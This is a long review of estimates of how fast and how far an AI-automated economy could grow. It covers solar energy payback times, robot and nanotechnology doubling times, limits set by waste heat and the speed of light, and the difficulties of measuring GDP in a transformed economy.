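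Binder's main case, 1,000 km with storage, has an energy payback time of about 10 days at today's energy use and 3 days at the minimum. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials. The supply of rare elements is a more immediate problem. Known reserves of iodine and cesium, both used in the perovskite, would run out at around 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's current energy use. At the growth rates this system allows, reaching that level would take only a few weeks. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder expects that designs without cesium are possible.

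### Factories and delays

These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the factories. In an ordinary economy that energy is negligible, because a factory spreads it over decades of output. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average age of equipment is 1/g, so when growth is fast, the average machine has produced little output over which to spread the energy used to build it.

Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a machine has to run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy that went into the machine. A vat for smelting aluminum takes 2.6 terajoules to build and turns out metal worth 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. A plant for making power electronics takes 151 days. Multiplying each step's share of the payback time by its breakeven time and adding up the results gives a single figure S. The payback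 time then becomes τ + gS, and setting the growth rate equal to one over the payback time gives

S × g² + τ × g = 1

With a payback time of 10.4 days and S equal to 154, the system grows 5.4% a day and doubles in 13 days. It would double in 7 days if building the factories took no resources.

Delays matter because energy spent early could have gone into growth instead. Each unit of energy spent L days before a panel starts work counts as e^(gL) units. The physical processing takes a day or two on average, and new panels may have to wait for sunrise. Factories take longer. Binder estimates two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for furnaces that would crack if heated too quickly.

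| Design | Doubling time with free factories and no delays | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Binder then adds a delay of up to 12 days for transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, and the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

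The factories are the weakest part of the calculation. Claude estimated how light each plant could be and how quickly robots could build it. Its estimate of a few weeks is very fast for plants that now take a year or two. If the plants needed as much equipment as today's factories do, the 1,000 km system with storage would double in 32 days rather than 13, before any delays. Even if every plant took a full year to build, the doubling time by Binder's method would rise only from 16 days to about seven weeks. Most of the factories would then be under construction at any time, but the system would still produce enough energy to build them. Whether there would also be enough machines and chips is a separate question.

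### How much the energy limit says about the whole economy

Binder's result bounds only the energy sector. With today's methods, energy is the slowest sector to reproduce itself, but other sectors constrain growth almost as much. If energy were free and nothing else changed, the maximum growth rate in his input-output model would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

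For the whole economy to double in weeks, every other essential sector would also need a redesign as drastic as the one Binder gives to solar power. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He has no estimate for chips, robots and vehicles, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing, but thinks they would plausibly be slower. There is no simple physical quantity, like the energy in a kilogram of aluminum, from which to calculate how quickly a chip factory could build another.

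His figures describe one design, not a strict physical limit on energy production. A thinner panel or a shorter power line would reduce the time needed to recover the energy spent on construction. Given his figures, energy is a poor reason to dismiss doubling times of a month or two, and any limit that rules them out would have to come from something else.

### From robot factories to nanotechnology

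Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, try to estimate the speed of the whole process in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and telling them what to do. They estimate that output could rise about tenfold: individual workers would become about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers who moved to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

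In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. One compares the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, so they would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Running the factories day and night roughly makes up for the cost of robot labor, and better management by AI might cut the time to a year or less.

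The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that works around the clock and matches the best workers might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, which the factory's owners expect to recover over about ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, new factories would have to recover their cost about ten times faster, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers bring it back down to about one year.

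The second stage would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Halving the cost takes one to ten doublings in the chemical industry, one to two and a half in computer hardware, and about three in the economy as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

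This is hyperbolic growth. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the robot population, it rises as the cube root of that population. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the formula gives an infinite population in a little over four years. The calculation therefore stops when robots run out of energy. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion that each used as much energy as a human body. Reaching 100 trillion takes 30 doublings. By then, the robot population could double in a few days under the cautious assumption, a few hours under the middle one, and less than a second under the most aggressive one.

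The last figure is impossible for anything that runs on sunlight, because even Binder's on-site panels, made with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, take about ten hours to generate the energy used to make them. Starting from humanoid robots also inflates the speed-up. They are new and rare, so they have many doublings left, but the factories, mines and power plants they depend on are already numerous. The world's energy use could double only about nine times before it reached the same 5% of sunlight. Over those nine doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks if the growth rate doubles with every three of them, or to three and a half months if it doubles with every five. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in other kinds of equipment could hold robots back.

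### Biology as a guide to the fastest machines

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things out of individual atoms and molecules. Nobody has built such machines, so Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide. They set aside bacteria, some of which double in hours, as probably too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. They conclude that "days or weeks" is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

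A reader objected that the fruit fly shows its speed is achievable but doesn't set an upper limit, since evolution did not optimize for copying large animals as fast as possible. Cell biology supports the objection, because cells might divide faster than they do in nature if they had smaller genomes and simpler ribosomes, the large molecular complexes that make proteins. According to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, the time it takes to build ribosomes is one of the limits on how fast cells divide. This is the same kind of payback time as Binder's, since ribosomes have to make the proteins for new ribosomes.

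On the other hand, animals have an advantage over an industrial economy, because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while the economy has to start from rock, water and air. Organisms that live on sunlight are a fairer comparison. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, and the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double in a couple of hours. It is therefore physically possible for a system to copy itself in hours from sunlight and simple chemicals. But almost every cell in these organisms catches light or absorbs nutrients. Algae do not make electricity, hold up a roof or send energy across a continent, and the equipment for doing these things takes most of the energy in Binder's system.

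Microbes also grow quickly because water surrounds each one, bringing in nutrients and carrying away heat. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small machines would have the same advantage, since they have more surface for their weight. Another commenter pointed out that the advantage disappears when the machines pile up. The ones in the middle can get materials and lose heat only through the outside of the pile, just like the parts of one large machine. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tons, or roughly 2 kg per square meter of the Earth's surface. Nine more doublings would bring that to about a ton per square meter. Large machines can also get more surface for their weight by being flat, as Binder's panels are.

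Sunlight sets a similar limit. One of Binder's panels supplies about 3.5 megajoules per square meter a day. If new equipment takes 10 megajoules per kilogram to make, which is less than steel takes now, each square meter of panels can power the production of about a third of a kilogram a day, however small the machines are. An economy with 10 kg of equipment per square meter of panels would take about 20 days to double. To double every day, it could have no more than half a kilogram per square meter. Fusion power would avoid this limit, but its waste heat would still have to escape through the surface of the machines.

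Binder reaches a similar conclusion about nanotechnology. Microscopic machines that stored power overnight and sent it over long distances would still need batteries and cables, which chemical bonds and electrical resistance would limit as they do today, so their energy supply would take weeks to double. If the machines could use all their power where and when it was generated, the main constraint would be the thickness of the solar panels, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

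## How large could the economy get before energy, heat and distance stop it?

An economy that doubles every few weeks or months will soon be as large as it can get. Its maximum size depends on how much energy people can use and how much they can produce with each unit of it:

largest yearly output = most energy available per year × most output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, world energy use rose by 2.1% a year and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, according to *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025). Together they account for growth in gross world product (GWP) of about 3.3% a year. Physicists can estimate the maximum supply of energy fairly well, but nobody knows how far output per unit of energy could rise.

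### From one planet to the whole Sun

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilizations by their energy use. A Type I civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III that of its galaxy. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) recounts that Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year and calculated that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. Energy use has since grown by about 2% a year. If that continues, people will use as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun by around 2500, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026).

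*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) repeats Kardashev's exercise with faster growth. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper presents expansion into space as an engineering necessity if growth continues. It calculates the time left before energy use reaches a limit, t, with the formula for a level ceiling, t = k / r. Here r is the continuous growth rate of energy use. For a limit on yearly use, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. The table gives the paper's k for five limits and the dates that follow from the formula.

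| Limit | k | Years left at 1% growth | Years left at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water | 10.0 | 1,000 | 67 |
| All fuel on Earth, including fuel for nuclear fusion | 19.3 at 1% growth, 22.0 at 15% | 1,930 | 147 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 30.6 | 3,060 | 204 |
| Expansion to other stars at the speed of light | 43.6 at 1% growth, 35.5 at 15% | 4,360 | 237 |

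Almost all the fuel is deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn. The oceans hold enough to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years, which is longer than the Sun will last. At 15% growth, people would use it up in 147 years, but the heat from burning it that fast on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable first.

Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of data centers' electricity use. But data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a sixth of total energy use. Applying 15% to all energy use therefore starts the calculation far too high. Data centers growing at that rate would take about 40 years to match the world's present energy use, so each date in the last column should be about 40 years later. The Sun's whole output, for example, would last 244 years rather than 204.

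Even this starting point may be too high, because Nachtrieb and Smith count all data centers as AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that AI uses only 10% to 20% of data centers' electricity, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's total. Starting from that lower share adds another 11 to 18 years. Nachtrieb and Smith avoid the main problem in a separate simulation, where AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and all other energy use by 2%. There, solar panels cover the land by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out in 2200.

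The assumption that 15% growth would continue for a century or more matters much more than the starting point. Gurovich shows that past data are not even enough to tell whether total energy use is growing linearly or exponentially. For 1965 to 2024, a straight line rising by a quarter of a terawatt each year fits as well as exponential growth of 2% a year. Energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years on the exponential curve and in 1.6 million billion years on the straight line.

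The physicist Thomas Murphy had already made much the same calculation at a growth rate close to the historical one. His *Limits to economic growth* (2022) assumes that energy use grows from 18 terawatts by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, energy use would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's whole output in 1,300. The output of every star in the Milky Way would be enough for another 1,100 years, but light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The rule t = k / r gives nearly the same dates, so Murphy's limits are centuries away and Nachtrieb and Smith's are decades away almost entirely because the growth rates differ.

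Murphy draws the opposite conclusion. He uses the calculation to illustrate how absurd it is to extend past growth blindly, and he thinks energy use may peak within decades. In an earlier version, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he says the point is that his own assumptions are "deeply flawed".

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface now, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, even if that energy produces no carbon dioxide. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, waste heat would be comparable to the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

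The boiling point of water is an odd choice of limit, because people would be in serious trouble at much lower temperatures. Even with that limit, Nachtrieb and Smith's k of 10.0 is too high, because it implies that Earth's surface starts at −18°C, its temperature without any greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 15°C gives 9.3.

Balbi and Lingam give a simple formula for the warming from a given amount of waste heat:

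ΔT / T ≈ Q / (S × (1 − A))

Warming Earth by one degree would take 3.3 watts of waste heat per square meter. This estimate uses Earth's present temperature of 288 kelvins, the 1,360 watts per square meter of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, and the share of that sunlight that Earth reflects, about 30%. Over the whole planet, the waste heat would total 1,700 terawatts, or roughly 85 times today's energy use.

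The table compares this with higher limits. The six-degree row uses the exact version of the formula. The last column starts from data centers' present energy use and leaves out growth in other energy use.

| Limit | Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if all energy use grows 15% | Years if only data centers grow 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree of warming | 85 | 190 | 30 | 70 |
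| 6 degrees, which might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide | 520 | 270 | 42 | 80 |
| A runaway greenhouse effect | 600–1,300 | 280–310 | 43–48 | 83–87 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point | 22,000 | 430 | 67 | 106 |

The runaway greenhouse figures come from climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight is enough to start the process. Abbot and Malani used these models to check Murphy's estimate of when the oceans would boil, and it moved from about 400 years away to about 300. Lowering the limit from boiling oceans to one degree of warming cuts the permissible energy use by a factor of more than 250, but at 15% growth, energy use reaches the lower limit only 37 years earlier.

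The one-degree limit is probably still too high, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapor in warmer air. For the waste heat expected over the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 degrees of warming, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54.

Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear or fossil power, since the sunlight would have arrived anyway. It still adds some heat, because dark panels absorb light that would otherwise have gone back into space. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore go too far when they conclude from the first point that solar power is "thermodynamically safe". In Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels that turned all their light into usable power would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. At a more realistic efficiency of 25%, they would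 add 1.2 units. A coal plant releases two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, according to Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. The electricity also turns into heat after it is used, which brings the total to three units.

For the same warming, people could use about two and a half times as much electricity from solar panels as from coal or nuclear plants, which is a little over one extra doubling. Binder estimates that his thin panels could supply 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land. By the same formula, they would warm the planet by about 4 degrees unless people made other surfaces brighter to compensate.

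Shading the planet would help more. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so blocking all of it would let people release 6,000 times today's waste heat without any warming. But at 15% growth, this would postpone the one-degree limit by less than 30 years.

Abbot and Malani note that moving industry into space would remove the limit on Earth. Cooling would still be difficult, because machines in space have no air or water to carry heat away and can lose it only by radiation. Zhu and Zhu expect orbital data centers to need radiators covering several square kilometers.

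Waste heat could slow growth gradually. Curtis and Lugauer built a growth model in which warming reduces both output and the rate of technological progress. Technology improves by 1.9% a year, and the heat released per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year. Compared with an economy without heat damage, output per person is less than 1% lower in 2100, 19% lower in 2200 and 67% lower in 2300. Growth eventually settles at 0.4% a year, the same rate at which heat per unit of output falls. The model assumes that people never respond to the damage by investing more in reducing heat, though they surely would if it became this large.

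Abbot and Malani used an economic model to predict when the economy would reach the heat limit, and found that small changes in the assumptions moved the date by centuries. They held output growth at its historical rate and calculated how much energy the economy would need. The key parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economy reaches the limit in less than 200 years if β is 1.1, but never reaches it if β is 0.9.

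Much of this sensitivity comes from the form of the model. Energy accounts for only 2% of production in the model, so making up for a 1% shortfall in output takes about 64% more energy. No real economy would respond to slow innovation that way, so the model's dates are a poor guide to when heat would become a problem. The paper's simpler calculation is more useful. If population stopped growing while income per person and energy efficiency kept improving at their past rates, energy use would grow by only 0.5% a year, and the time left would more than quadruple.

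### Why space cannot sustain exponential growth

The speed of light limits how quickly people could reach new sources of energy. Suppose they set out from the Sun in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years, they have reached everything within a sphere of radius ct. If stars are spread evenly, with an average output of ρ per unit of volume, the energy available is

E = ρ × (4/3) × π × (ct)³

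Everything here is constant except t³. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the total, and since the derivative of t³ is 3t²,

growth rate = 3t² / t³ = 3 / t

Energy use can therefore grow by at most 3% a year after a century of expansion, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Starting with some energy already available lowers these percentages. No technology can change this unless it allows travel faster than light.

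Real expansion would be slower. Ships would travel below the speed of light and take time to build new collectors when they arrived. The Milky Way is a disc only about a thousand light-years thick, so once people had reached its upper and lower edges, they could reach new stars only by spreading outward through the disc. The energy available would then grow roughly as the square of t, the time since expansion began, and the growth rate would fall to 2/t.

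Nachtrieb and Smith use the same geometry to find where exponential growth has to end. For energy use to grow at a rate r, the radius of the civilization's sphere must grow at r/3, because volume rises as the cube of the radius. The edge of a sphere of radius X then moves outward at rX/3, which reaches the speed of light when X is 3c/r. At 1% growth, this limiting radius is 300 light-years, and the civilization is using about 440,000 times the Sun's output. At 15% growth, the radius is 20 light-years and energy use is about 130 times the Sun's output. This is why their k is lower for faster growth.

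Very fast growth could not continue once the economy was using all of the Sun's energy output. An economy that doubled every year would need a second sun one year later, but the nearest other star is more than four light-years away.

A much more generous limit comes from *exponentials vs the universe*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong that treats order, rather than energy, as the scarce resource. Every use of energy increases disorder, and matter reaches its greatest possible disorder when it collapses into a black hole. At 2% growth, people would use up the solar system's capacity for disorder in about 4,000 years and the galaxy's in about 7,000. The second figure is too high, because nobody could reach the whole galaxy in 7,000 years. Even this limit, which assumes near-perfect use of all matter, allows exponential growth for only a few times longer than the Sun's output does.

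### How much output each unit of energy can support

The economy could keep growing after its energy supply stopped growing if people kept producing more with each unit of energy, but physical work has little room left for such gains. About two thirds of the energy people use is wasted, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* (2023), so eliminating all waste would only triple the useful part. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the maximum possible efficiency for white light. He expects gains of much less than tenfold in most uses. A tenfold gain would add 2.3 to k, which is 100 years of growth at 2.3% a year but only 15 years at 15%.

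Computing has far more room to improve. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum energy = k_B × T × ln 2

T is the temperature, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

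Davidson and colleagues used the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a limit on the efficiency of AI chips. A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for the steps in between. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The best chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, so efficiency could improve about three-million-fold before reaching the limit. Only about a 200-fold improvement looks possible with the present type of chip.

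Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backward, could in principle use less energy. Colder computers could also erase more bits per joule, but they would shed heat more slowly, because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A computer in space at 30 kelvins rather than 300 would need a tenth as much energy per bit, but each square meter of its radiator could shed only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the same radiator would support a thousandth as much computing.

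The heat limit restricts how much thinking computers could do on Earth. Using 1,700 terawatts would warm the planet by one degree. If 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain, as in Binder's estimates, early-2025 chips could use that much power to run about 2,000 virtual minds for every living person. Chips at Landauer's limit could run about 6 billion per person.

Better software could add to this by making each operation achieve more. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 10^13 times as efficient, mostly by learning more from the same amount of computing. They start from a guess that training GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10^29 operations, while a human's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching the brain would make training 10^5 times as efficient. They multiply this by 10^4 to 10^12 to account for better data and better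 algorithms than the brain's, and take the middle of the range.

This is much weaker evidence than Landauer's limit. It assumes that an operation in a computer can be as useful as one in a brain, and its largest factor is a judgment about how far evolution fell short of the best possible design. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in AI computing, adjusted for efficiency |
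|---|---|
| Software | 10^13 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 10^6 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | 10^5 |
| Further growth, using the whole output of the Sun | 10^9 |

The first two rows multiply to 10^19. If the value of the economy rose in proportion to AI computing, that would add 44 to k, more than using the Sun's whole output would add. But most energy now goes into heating, moving and shaping things. If people keep wanting more food, buildings and travel along with more computing, these uses will limit total output even if computing becomes almost free. The plausible gain in output per unit of energy ranges from less than tenfold to many billionfold, depending on how much of what people value turns out to be computation and whether value needs energy at all.

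### How long the fastest growth could last

The rate ceiling from the energy payback calculation can be combined with the level ceiling. Binder's panels could supply 6,000 terawatts from all the world's land, an increase of roughly 300-fold from about 18 or 20 terawatts, or just over eight doublings. Murphy's independent estimate for panels on land is similar, at 7,000 terawatts. The table shows how long it would take to reach three limits from 20 terawatts if output grows in proportion to energy use.

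| Limit | Doublings | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree of warming from waste heat | 6.4 | 150 years | 17 years | 6.4 years | 3.4 months |
| Solar panels on all land | 8.2 | 190 years | 22 years | 8.2 years | 4.3 months |
| The whole output of the Sun | 44 | 1,030 years | 117 years | 44 years | no estimate |

The 16-day doubling time is Binder's figure for his main solar design. If the whole economy could grow that fast, it would cover the land with panels in just over four months. In his slowest case, where each doubling takes about a month, it would take about eight months. The 16-day figure is for panels on the ground, so it can't be used to estimate how fast people could build collectors around the Sun.

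Better technology would extend this period only slightly. The most efficient solar cells that physics allows would turn about 70% of sunlight into electricity, compared with 20% in Binder's system. Such cells would raise the limit to about 21,000 terawatts and add less than two doublings. A tenfold gain in output per unit of energy would add just over three more. At 16 days per doubling, the two improvements together would prolong growth by less than three months.

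A ceiling on the economy's size also limits its average growth over long periods, however fast it can grow at its peak. If people stayed on Earth, used 300 times as much energy and got ten times as much output from each unit, the economy would become 3,000 times as large. Growing that much in a century would mean averaging 8% a year. To average 30% a year for a century, people would have to move most industry into space or raise output per unit of energy by a factor of several hundred million.

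## What would GDP measure in an economy changed beyond recognition?

Saying that an economy could become 3,000 times as large means comparing the total output of two very different economies. Statisticians can't directly add tons of steel to hours of surgery, so they weight each quantity by its price. Over a few years, the choice of which year's prices to use usually matters little. If the economy is transformed, that choice can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

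### Prices as weights

BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), part of the handbook for the US national accounts, explains the problem with two kinds of fruit:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |

At year 1 prices, output rises from $5.00 to $6.00, or 20%. At year 2 prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9.00, or 6%. Both figures are correct. They differ because apples cost twice as much as oranges in year 1 but only slightly more in year 2, so the extra apples count for more at year 1 prices.

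Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. It now calculates growth from each year to the next twice, once at each year's prices, and takes the geometric mean. For the fruit, this is the square root of 1.200 × 1.059, or growth of 12.7%. BEA then multiplies the yearly results together to form a chained index, whose weights are never more than a year out of date.

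When the steps are short, a chained index follows a simple rule:

growth of real output = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to output.

### A good that becomes a million times more plentiful

Suppose an economy produces only food and computing. Over 20 years, food output stays the same, while the quantity of computing rises a millionfold and its price falls by the same factor. People therefore keep spending the same share of their income on computing. The table shows how much output grows in total, with the annual rate in parentheses.

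| Share of spending on computing | At the first year's prices | At the last year's prices | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000-fold (93%) | 2-fold (3.5%) | 1,000-fold (41%) |
| 10% | 100,000-fold (78%) | 1.11-fold (0.5%) | 4-fold (7%) |
| 1% | 10,000-fold (58%) | 1.01-fold (0.05%) | 1.15-fold (0.7%) |

The physical change is the same in every cell. Measured at the first year's prices, the economy has gained a lot, because it now makes a million times as much computing, which was expensive then. Measured at the final year's prices, it has gained little, because the computing it started with was worth almost nothing. Whether the economy passed the 30% threshold for explosive growth therefore depends on the method and on how much people spend on computing.

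Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. That is true of an index that uses recent prices throughout, but too strong for a chained index, in which growth in computing counts heavily for as long as people spend a lot on it. People often spend a smaller share of their income on a good once they have plenty of it, though, and its growth then counts for less.

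Valuing every year's output at the first year's prices would not solve the problem. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At $2 a liter, the juice would be worth more than 20 million times the world's yearly output, though the economy would not have changed much.

Chaining also has its own defect, because the result can depend on the path the economy takes as well as on where it starts and ends. In another of Trammell's examples, food output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Real growth falls below 5% because people now spend part of their income on the slower-growing good, even though they have just as much food as before and music as well. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further. The economy then has as much food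 as if nobody had invented quartets, but a lower real GDP.

This can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and would buy goods in the same proportions however rich they became. In reality, the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do. Economists have known about the problem since the 1970s, but most growth models assume it away.

Trammell's most extreme case has an endless series of goods, each with its own finite-time singularity, the date on which it becomes free and unlimited. People spend nothing on free goods, so as each good becomes free, their spending shifts to goods that are still scarce, and real growth stays constant. If a good takes a century to go from barely affordable to free, the growth rate is 4% a year.

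### New goods and the price of light

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter. He then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He wanted to know what people had paid for light itself, rather than for firewood, candles or bulbs.

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) extended this price back to Babylonian times and compared it with a conventional price index for lighting. Nordhaus found that since the start of the 19th century, the conventional index had overstated the rise in the price of light, and so understated the growth in its quantity, by a factor of 900 to 1,600. An index that tracks the price of candles and later of bulbs leaves out the drop in the cost of light when people switch from one to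 the other.

Statisticians have better methods now. For computers, they estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, and adjust the price index when the features improve. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis acknowledges that no method is perfect in every situation.

Correcting the price of light alone would hardly change total output. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* reports that light use per person in the United Kingdom rose 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000, while its cost fell to less than one three-thousandth and income per person rose 15-fold. On these figures, the share of income spent on light fell to a seventh of its 1800 level or less. If that share averaged 1%, the 6,500-fold increase would add only about 9% to chained output over two centuries. The same error may affect many other goods, however, which is a larger concern.

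Light is the same good in every century, but most modern goods, such as antibiotics, have no ancient counterpart and so no ancient price. In Roodman's series, the world economy was 46,000 times as large in 2019 as in 10,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of about 1,900, which has a clear meaning. Growth in income per person accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. Without ancient prices for most modern goods, nobody can calculate that factor at ancient prices, and chaining together growth over shorter periods would require spending records for all 12,000 years. The 24 is therefore partly a convention, and another reasonable convention could give a very different number.

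Forecasts of fast growth would soon run into the same difficulty. After 25 years of 30% growth, output would be about 700 times as large. Trammell notes that this is a bigger gap than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today.

One partial remedy is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a new product, which helps to measure the value of free software. But a survey can cover only goods that already exist, and measured growth would still depend on the route the economy took.

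### When machines produce for machines

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report, Korinek begins by asking what is supposed to grow. Economists designed GDP from a human point of view. It counts final goods, meaning those that people consume and those that firms invest in to produce more later, but doesn't separately count the goods that firms use up in production.

| Use of output | Example in an automated economy | Does GDP count it? |
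|---|---|---|
| Final consumption | A meal or an operation for a person | Yes |
| Investment | A robot or a data center | Yes, when someone builds it |
| Intermediate goods | The steel in the robot, or the electricity that runs the data center | Only as part of the value of the final product |

Most of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, is in the last row. Korinek therefore thinks AI could take off while GDP, measured from the human side, stagnates. That measure could even fall if AI systems bid up the price of energy that people need.

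He compares this to two islands that trade with each other. People live on one and sell oil. AIs live on the other and sell services, and their technology improves twofold every year. The services are amazing but make up only a small part of what people consume, and oil gets more expensive every year. Human GDP rises modestly, but if the AIs kept their own accounts, their GDP would almost double every year.

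The objection is weaker for an economy that mainly builds more machines, because GDP includes investment. In the earlier example of an economy with only steel and machines, GDP is the $100 of machines produced each year, since the $50 of steel is an intermediate good. It grows by 40% a year although nobody consumes anything. A chained index would also show this growth if machines became very cheap, because new machines have half the weight in the index as long as they receive half of all spending.

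Human GDP stagnates in Korinek's story partly because the accounts exclude the AI island, including whatever the AIs invest there. Gross world product (GWP) would grow very fast if it covered both islands. His scenario is therefore better evidence about how people might live than about how much the world could produce. Statisticians would also have to decide, for the first time, whether energy that an AI uses for its own purposes, rather than to serve a customer, is final consumption.

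The line between investment and intermediate goods would also matter more. National accounts normally count equipment as investment only if it lasts more than a year. Binder's solar film, for example, would last one year. If it lasted 11 months, the accounts could treat most of the energy system's expansion as a running cost and leave it out of GDP.

### Counting energy, computers or robots

Physical quantities avoid the problem of prices, but each covers only part of the economy.

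| Measure | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | The unit means the same in every century, and physical limits apply to it directly | A lamp that gives the same light with less power looks like a decline |
| Computing operations | It follows the resource that AI depends on most | It ignores better software, and everything that isn't computing |
| Number of robots | It corresponds to the capital stock in models of full automation | Someone has to decide how many small robots equal one large one |

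Trammell suggests energy use as the measure of how quickly civilization is using up the universe's resources. As a measure of output, energy use leaves out gains in efficiency, which accounted for more than a third of the growth in gross world product between 1965 and 2020.

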